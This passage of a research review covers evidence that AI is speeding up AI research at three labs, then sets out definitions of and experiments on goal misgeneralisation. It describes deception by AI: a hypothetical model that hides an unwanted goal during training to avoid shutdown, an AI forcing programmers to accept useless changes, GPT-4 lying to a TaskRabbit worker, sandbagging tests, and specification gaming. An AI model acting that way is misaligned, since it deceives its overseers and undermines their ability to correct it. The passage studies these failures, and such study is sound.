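OpenAI published a second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

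These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The rate could rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned which tasks suit them. It could also understate improvement if researchers started to delegate harder work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

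Anthropic gives each new model the same kind of assignment, so that changing tasks don't distort the comparison. The model must make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results are useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was and should not be read as a speed-up of real training.

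Anthropic also gave agents an open research problem, which was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor for this problem is the performance of the weak supervisor itself. The ceiling is the performance of the strong model after training on correct answers. Researchers measure a supervision method by the share of the gap it recovers:

(performance with the method − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

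Claude agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They recovered 97% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores, using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the agents would have scored 79.4 and the humans 64.6.

The comparison was not on equal time, because the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as long as two people work in a week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a score to raise. The result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. The project is good evidence that agents can search for solutions to a well-defined research problem, but the method they found did not clearly improve the next Claude model.

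### Why faster work may not bring faster progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of those hours go ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 hours. It is finished about 3.6 times as fast, not ten times. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

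Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the part that AI leaves unchanged.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share goes 10 times as fast | Whole project, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

In the 100-hour example, the unchanged work grows from 20% of the project's time to 71%, so speeding up the other tasks further saves little time. AlphaEvolve's faster routine cut Gemini's training time by only 1% because of the same limitation. Anthropic reports that human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing much of it.

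Computing power may be a tighter limit, because faster coding does not shorten a training run's wait for chips. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models, the Astra class, to more secure environments. Within a week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently already had other uses for them.

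Amdahl's law assumes that people keep the same mix of work, which they may not. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, but that they now tried many more ideas. Some of these might lead to discoveries they would otherwise have missed. The formula is therefore a reason to doubt that a tenfold gain on individual tasks makes overall progress ten times faster, but it can't replace a measurement of that progress.

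### The pace at Google DeepMind

To measure how fast AI is improving, companies need to compare models from different years on one scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, and AI companies have made versions that include their unreleased models. If AI were accelerating AI research, the score should rise by more points each month than before.

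Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI is automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

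AI use at Google grew rapidly over the same period without a measurable change in pace. The News International reports that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, and that the share of code changes with roughly that much AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

Koray Kavukcuoglu's statement in November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's progress seems to conflict with this. According to Faisal (2026), *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, he made the statement in an interview with the *Financial Times* and credited AI with better models and faster releases, but did not claim that the loop ran on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. They offered different trade-offs between speed and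 depth, so the short gaps between them do not mean that the best model was improving faster.

Both positions can be true. If each advance in AI takes more research than the last, a company needs ever more research effort to keep its index rising steadily. AI assistance could supply the extra effort and be a major cause of progress without making progress any faster. The pace may also have changed between the period covered by the safety report and late November, but an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence of that than a measured index would be.

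### The pace at Anthropic

METR reached a different result at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is unusual because outsiders saw scores for models that the company had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. That judgement concerned well-specified tasks, on which success is easiest to measure, so it is narrower than AP's (2026) summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly.

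Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Its scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That estimate depends on several choices:

- The uncertainty in each model's score gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8 times.
- Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.
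- The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.
- Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

A test score has no natural unit, so whether progress on any index looks steady or accelerating depends partly on how far apart the index places easy and hard tasks. Google's steady rise is open to doubt for the same reason.

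The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the results for public models alone could instead be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos, with progress at the same rate before and after it. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible because they continue the steeper trend. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

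Even a real acceleration could have causes other than AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026. If the pace doubled, AI alone would then have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure, and one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

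Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions, disclosed where the redactions mattered, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding therefore deserves more weight than Anthropic's own announcements but less than a published experiment.

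Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had sped up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

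Doubling the pace would require a much larger gain in the work of individual researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If growth in compute stays the same, progress in algorithms has to become about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
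2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour × compute. With compute unchanged, a gain of 2 to 3 times then requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra puts it at about 10 times.

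In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. Cotra finds the agreement with her estimate striking, but she calls her own figure very uncertain, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation still shows how one company could have both a tenfold gain in labour and a doubling of progress.

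### Longer tasks: feedback or spending?

METR also tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. Anthropic reports that this horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

Time horizons began to grow faster before AI was doing much AI research. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code until February 2025, so its help can't explain much of the early change. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning at the time, and *METR Time Horizons* says this new method raised capabilities while using only a fraction of total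 training compute. It treats a meaningful speed-up of research by AI as a future possibility.

Anthropic's own examples do not show whether the acceleration continued. Claude Opus 3 could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. That is about 4.5 doublings in the first year and three in the second. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a statistical interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. The interval is wide because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The second year could have brought from about 1.8 to 5.5 doublings.

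Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) updated METR's tests in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks to measure newer models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

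In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks also exaggerate what AI can do in a real company. An extrapolation from benchmark scores put the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam estimated about 12 minutes from OpenAI's in-house data (133 times shorter) and about 9 minutes from Google's (177 times shorter). When he compared estimates for the same models, the gaps narrowed to 33-fold and 41-fold. He considers the objection that some in-house tasks may be impossible, in which case no agent could reach 80%. Anthropic might also be well ahead of the other two companies. Still, the comparison is a strong reason not to use growth in benchmark time horizons to measure how much research a company can hand over to AI.

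Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which helps to produce better models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. This feedback loop could speed up progress even if AI did no research. Longer task horizons are consistent with both this loop and AI-assisted research, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

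### Choosing the next experiment

Companies still mostly leave high-level research planning to people, so better judgement by AI could remove an important bottleneck. A model that chose better experiments could also produce more discoveries with the same computing power.

Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off course. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude then judged the suggestions, knowing how each session had turned out. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researchers had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge compared only proposals, not the results of carrying them out. A stronger test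 would let different models choose experiments and have the same coding agent run them, so that programming skill could not affect the comparison.

The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that newer models choose next steps better, but it does not show why. Engineers could have produced the same gain with larger training runs and more data, without help from earlier models. A feedback loop requires that better models do better research and that this research makes the next models improve faster. Anthropic's comparison is modest evidence that newer models are better at research, and METR's assessment of the company is the most direct evidence that AI's research is speeding up progress.

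### Two readings of the company data

One interpretation is that AI has begun to accelerate AI research, starting where AI was most capable. If so, Google's index stayed steady because Google was behind Anthropic or measured too early. METR found no clear bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further within a year. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up makes the next come sooner, would lead to superintelligence within a year.

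On the other reading, AI is a useful tool, but more chips, more staff and new training methods explain most of the progress, and people still decide what to work on. Google's index fits this reading well. Anthropic's faster progress could be a recovery from a slow period, or could partly result from how its index spaces out tasks. METR's lowest estimate, 1.1 times, would be hard to distinguish from no change.

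The evidence favours some AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, mainly because METR saw the unreleased models and ruled out faster growth in training compute. The evidence that this acceleration compounds is much weaker. A single large gain in researchers' productivity could double the rate of progress and leave it there, whereas in the growth model, feedback keeps raising the rate as ability rises. Cotra's third step is an indirect argument that AI's contribution must already be growing, but it depends on how quickly easy ideas run out, which nobody has measured well.

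Outsiders judge all three companies by data that the companies supply themselves. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether its agents had succeeded, and Anthropic used Claude to judge Claude's work sessions. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, since rapid progress attracts customers and investors, and to understate it, since it may trigger stricter safety rules. A series of swap tests, in which similar research teams work with different generations of model, would provide more direct evidence of compounding.

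## What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Faster AI research would make AI systems more powerful, but the takeover argument also depends on some of them pursuing a wrong goal. Goal misgeneralisation is one way they could acquire such a goal. Researchers usually have to infer a trained network's goal from its behaviour, whereas anyone could ask the office assistant with the yellow envelopes what the sorting was for. The two standard definitions, both from 2022, set out how to make this inference.

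### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for systems trained with rewards. It occurs if a system earns low reward in a new environment because it appears to optimise a different reward, while still acting capably. The paper makes "appears to" precise by comparing two explanations of the system's behaviour. The system may be an agent, which chooses actions because they serve some goal, or a device, which follows a fixed rule that nothing has optimised.

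Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. In slightly simplified notation, the two explanations give it the probabilities

*A*(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*), added up over all rewards *R*,

*D*(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) × η(*d*), added up over all devices *d*.

*A* is the agent mixture and *D* the device mixture. The other symbols have these meanings:

- *R* is a reward function, which represents one goal the system might have, and *d* is one fixed rule for choosing actions.
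- *p*(τ | *R*) is the probability of the behaviour if the system pursues *R*. A common choice makes it proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), so that behaviour is more probable the more reward it would earn.
- *p*(τ | *d*) is the probability that rule *d* produces the behaviour.
- η is the weight that the observer gives to each goal or rule before seeing any behaviour. The weights in each mixture add up to 1.

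A system's goal has misgeneralised if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its runs there, *A*(τ) is greater than *D*(τ).

Suppose a robot on a grid makes ten moves, each from a different square, and ends up in a corner. If the devices are all the rules that assign one of four moves to each square, with equal weights, then *D* is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. If the goal is equally likely to be any of 50 squares, and a robot heading for that corner would take this exact route one time in ten, then *A* is at least 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500. *A* is therefore at least 2,000 times *D*, which favours the agent explanation. But the result depends on the weights. An observer who gave a lot of weight to simple rules, such as "always move right", might classify a robot that only moved right as a device.

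The definition worked as intended when Langosco and colleagues calculated both mixtures for a small grid. A policy that kept going to the goal's old location was several million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere was about 14 times as probable under the device mixture as under the agent mixture. They acknowledge that sensible weights for goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

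Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a definition that covers any learning system and needs no mixtures. A system is capable of a task if people could quickly tune it to do the task well, compared with training it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new situation is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They required three things of their examples:

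1. The system behaves well in training and then badly in the new situation.
2. It visibly keeps clear abilities there.
3. Observers can attribute a goal to it, because there is some non-trivial task at which its behaviour is close to the best possible.

The definitions differ over systems that can't do the intended task. A robot might be trained to deliver parcels to a blue desk that is always by a window. In a new building, the desk is up a flight of stairs the robot can't climb, and the robot delivers every parcel to the nearest window. Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the robot earns low reward while heading purposefully for windows. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. Their definition is more useful for judging danger, because it picks out systems that could have done what people wanted but did something else.

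*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) proposes a third definition, which compares whole policies. The system must behave approximately like a maximiser of the proxy in both the old and the new environments, while a maximiser of the intended reward would behave that way only in the old ones. This definition needs no weights or tuning, but researchers have to know what the best policy for each goal looks like.

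None of these definitions requires the network to contain a goal. A system can meet all three without being one of Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizers, which search through possible plans.

### When it can happen

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, training must be varied enough for the system to learn skills that still work in new situations. Otherwise, it tends to memorise sequences of actions and fails when anything changes. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but diverges from it later.

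*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) quantifies the second condition. Let α be the share of training situations in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, and β the larger share after training. The risk of learning the proxy is greatest when α is close to 0, and the proxy does most damage when β is close to 1. For example, if α is 0.001, a system trained in 10,000 mazes encounters only about ten in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

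Training can easily meet both conditions, because it may vary thousands of details and leave one important feature fixed. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that arranges a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she likes to meet friends in restaurants. The goals "book restaurants" and "book what she prefers" then lead to the same bookings. Once the pandemic starts, she prefers video calls, but the scheduler may go on booking tables. Its designers could have included a pandemic in the training data only if they had thought of one.

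A system that meets both conditions may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on its inductive biases (the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others) and partly on chance, such as the network's random starting parameters. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to favour proxies that rely on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. The analogy makes it plausible that a network will learn a proxy, but does not show which one. Shah and colleagues say that their concept cannot be used to predict whether training will produce the intended goal.

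### Nearby failures

*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay by Richard Ngo, sorts a trained system's possible behaviour in a new environment into four kinds. The table uses this report's terms for the failures.

| Behaviour | Reward by the original formula | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent | Usually low | Capability misgeneralisation |
| Competent and desirable | Usually high | Aligned behaviour |
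| Competent but undesirable | High | Specification gaming |
| Competent but undesirable | Low | Goal misgeneralisation |

Goal misgeneralisation is usually more dangerous than capability misgeneralisation, because a system that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes than one that gets stuck or acts at random, which rarely achieves anything.

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation need different remedies. The CoastRunners agent was gaming its specification, so its designers could have changed the reward formula. In goal misgeneralisation the formula is already right, so designers have to change the training situations or the way the system generalises.

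Classifiers that rely on spurious features are closer to goal misgeneralisation. The classifier that judged tumours by the ruler in the picture also learned something that worked in training and failed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues think it is hard to separate skills from goals in such a system. They can do so in reinforcement learning, where skill roughly corresponds to knowing how the environment works and the goal to knowing what earns reward. The border is still not sharp, because Shah and colleagues' definition, read literally, could cover the tumour classifier. It detects rulers very well and might quickly learn to detect tumours if retrained. But saying that it "wants" to find rulers adds nothing to saying that it relies on a spurious feature.

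Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning. Typically, a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. This training rewards the wrong behaviour, so the feedback is incorrect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a milder effect with harmless data. After fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of a small model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.5% after fine-tuning on scatological texts. The training did not reward harm in either case, but that does not mean the model had acquired a harmful goal, because fine-tuning may have undone some of its earlier safety training. The measurements are also fragile, since the share of answers counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta and colleagues scored identical answers with different judges and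 cut-offs.

Goal misgeneralisation and deliberate deception can occur together, but each can also occur alone. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that has an undesired goal and knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. It behaves exactly like the intended model throughout training, so even perfect feedback on its behaviour would be the same for both. If it later pursued its own goal, that would be goal misgeneralisation with deception. But a system that follows a proxy goal need not hide anything, and it may have no representation of what its designers wanted. A model that lies because a user told it to is deceptive without having misgeneralised a goal.

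### Cases on the border

Experts disagree about whether some failures come from a wrong reward or a wrong generalisation, although the distinction looks clear in simple games. In *Pop quiz*, Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2022 definition, describes asking more than ten full-time alignment researchers about two scenarios. In the first, an AI writes changes to software and earns a reward when programmers accept them. During training, the programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful. After release, the AI forces people to spend their days accepting useless changes. Most researchers blamed the reward. The second scenario adds that the AI was already planning this during training and wrote useful changes only to win trust. Almost all the researchers then blamed the generalisation. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario only adds information to the first.

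The failure is hard to classify because nobody specified what the reward would be in situations that never came up in training. If the rule was to reward changes that a programmer judges useful, the AI scores badly after its release and its goal has misgeneralised. If the rule was to reward changes that a programmer accepts, the AI scores very well and is gaming the specification. Both rules produce the same rewards throughout training. One commenter objected that a reward the system never received had no effect on it, so it makes little sense to classify the failure by that reward.

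Shah considers asking instead whether the feedback during training was good. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and only those, both scenarios are failures of generalisation. The second scenario becomes a failure of feedback if good feedback means rewarding only outputs produced for the right reasons, because the programmers rewarded useful work that the AI did to trick them. Shah concludes that many failures do not fit cleanly into either category.

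A slightly wrong reward raises the same problem in a milder form. Shah and colleagues could not decide whether harmful answers from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot, were goal misgeneralisation, because the people rating its answers may have preferred helpful ones even when the question was harmful. Ngo suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the behaviour. If correcting a few would have been enough, the reward was the main cause, but if the behaviour would have survived large corrections, the main cause was the system's inductive biases. This test is sensible, but the distinction it draws is a matter of degree, since rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a trained system does.

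Sometimes the designers never decided what they wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. This shows how the agent generalises, but the choice is an error only if the designers wanted a line rather than something yellow. Ngo expects this problem to grow as new situations become less like training, because there may then be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward. However, designers don't need a complete list of what they want. They can recognise forced labour as contrary to their wishes even if they never ruled it out in advance.

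### What it means for a system to have a goal

Both standard definitions attribute goals to a system based on its behaviour. Shah and colleagues took inspiration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires because this helps to explain and predict what it does. For example, someone playing against a chess program may predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. The attribution is justified to the extent that the predictions are good.

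A goal's fit with a system's past behaviour is not enough to show that the system has that goal, because any behaviour is optimal under some reward function. For example, a robot that spins on the spot is optimal under a reward for spinning. The 2022 definitions address this by weighting possible goals in advance or by requiring a "non-trivial" task, but an observer still has to choose the weights or decide what is trivial.

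*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective property that anyone can measure. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. However precisely an observer describes the goal, someone can add another condition that fits the same behaviour. Even a stone in a maze acts as well as it could if it wanted cheese, because it cannot move. Some formal measures exclude goals that a system cannot affect, but whether a system can affect a goal depends on how the observer models the situation. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

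That conclusion rules out a single correct description of a system's goal, but safety researchers can often manage without one. They may not need to know whether the mouse wants cheddar in particular, but they do need to know whether it wants cheese or wants to be in the corner where the cheese used to be. They can find out by moving the cheese.

Correctly predicting a system's new choices is better evidence of its goal than fitting its past ones. Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent that ran to the end wall of a game level was seeking the wall or just moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent continued through it every time it reached the wall, as expected if it was just moving right. Such experiments work best when the system clearly has the skills to pursue each candidate goal. Otherwise, its failure to pursue a goal may only mean that it doesn't know how.

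Real behaviour may not fit any single goal neatly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that was told to reach a square on a grid that also contained a useless key. The agent reached the square in 99% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its inefficient moves went towards the key. "Reach the square" describes the agent well but doesn't explain why it moved towards the key, and "collect keys" is clearly wrong as a description of its main goal.

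Researchers can also look for goals inside the network. Ngo proposes defining a network's goals as internal representations of outcomes, where the representations closely track how highly the network values those outcomes. On this definition, a network without such representations has no goals and is neither aligned nor misaligned. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the agent's position and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The agent's actions broadly matched this information.

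However, a network may contain information without using it, and a probe may detect something other than what its designers intended. Gupta and colleagues tested deception probes on harmless text and found that they often raised false alarms, for instance when a model was openly sarcastic or translating someone else's lie. Changing a representation and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted provides stronger evidence. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing one pattern of internal activity stopped language models from refusing harmful requests but hardly affected their general abilities. A comparable experiment on a proxy goal would show that the representation helps cause the behaviour, but not exactly how to describe the goal.

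Language models can also state a goal in the reasoning they write before acting. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) treats such statements as suggestive evidence but warns against reading them literally. In experiments where models changed their answers because of a hint, their written reasoning did not always mention the hint. A statement such as "I must avoid being shut down" is therefore a good reason for further tests, and it becomes more convincing if it predicts the model's behaviour when circumstances change.

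### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A scheming AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want. In the ape research, the chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and the recordings showed that trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a series of requests for an orange, with no grammar.

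They find four similar faults in research on scheming:

- Anecdotes carry too much weight. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to him about being blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser.
- Many studies lack a hypothesis or a control condition, and the controls in others are often too weak to support the claims. In one study, models gave more wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge when researchers told them to underperform than when researchers told them to answer correctly. This may show only that models follow instructions.
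- It is often unclear what would count as scheming. A model may waver between completing a task and shutting down because it has instructions to do both. A model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver too, and nobody would find that alarming.
- The language claims too much. Models can play many roles, and an actor who plays a gangster is not thereby a criminal.

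Summerfield and colleagues cite goal misgeneralisation as one reason to think scheming is possible in principle, and they praise some studies for good controls. Their criticism applies most strongly to experiments that give a language model a goal in its instructions, because obeying an instruction is not evidence of a goal learned in training. It applies less to experiments on small agents that receive no instructions and whose rewards are exactly known, although such an agent may still be following a simple fixed rule.

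One clear violation is enough to show that a model can break its rules and to refute a developer's claim that it always follows them. Neither conclusion needs a control group. A claim about what a model tends to do, however, requires rates and comparisons. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of tennis, where one bad line call may be an honest mistake, so only a pattern shows that a player cheats.

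Defenders of everyday words like "wants" can also use the actor analogy to support their case. If a model plays characters, it makes sense to talk about what a character wants, and users nearly always deal with the same character, the default assistant. That assistant's goals matter for safety whether or not there is an actor with its own goals behind it. This is a good defence of such words, but researchers still have to show that the character behaves consistently outside the test scenario they wrote.

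*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that some of the research has relied on anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, but still considers the behaviour that research has uncovered concerning. Others argue that waiting for strong evidence is itself risky, as it was with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues agree that weak evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring, and object only to describing it as strong.

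Claims about a system can rest on three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often the system does something in a given setting, functional evidence shows that this behaviour has harmful effects in realistic use, and causal evidence shows why it happens. The 2022 definitions of goal misgeneralisation require only behavioural evidence, as long as the intended goal is clear and the tests include situations where pursuing a proxy goal would lead to different behaviour. Showing that a network represents the proxy internally and acts because of it requires causal evidence, which would be especially valuable for predicting what a system will do in untested situations.

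## Goal misgeneralisation in small trained agents

The most direct way to test for goal misgeneralisation is to train an agent in an environment where two goals lead to the same actions, then place it in one where they lead to different actions. Small game-playing agents suit this test well because researchers know exactly what earned a reward, can train dozens of agents, and can move a single object while leaving everything else unchanged.

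### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game created to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin at the right-hand end. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot memorise a route. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the monsters and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

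An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident. To find out how often, Langosco and colleagues measured how many coins an agent would touch if the coins were invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agents' reward. The standard agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, compared with 55.5% for a program that only ran and jumped to the right. They put the difference down to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

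Langosco and colleagues' definition requires "low reward", and a success rate of 59% doesn't clearly qualify. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define how low the reward must be. The comparison with the baseline is more informative than the success rate because it shows that the coin had almost no effect on what the agent did.

Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, and increasing that share reduced misses further. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level, and those agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

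### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. These estimates helped determine which actions training reinforced. Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

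The actor and the critic had learned different proxies. In the test with a passable end wall, the actor kept moving right, but the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. An agent might therefore pursue a wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin may never have learned to detect it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second network to decide when such an agent should let an expert choose its next move. When this network received the game's image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the agent's internal activity, it called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and it tended to do so near ledges. The agent's internal activity therefore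 seems to contain little or no information about the coin.

If so, it would be misleading to say that the agent prefers the end of the level to the coin. Its behaviour could still meet Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires only that people could quickly tune the agent to do the intended task. Armstrong and colleagues' work suggests that such quick tuning is possible. Their standard agent trained for 200 million steps, and an agent that continued training with a better reward started turning back for coins after only 100,000 more steps.

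### Corners, gems and keys

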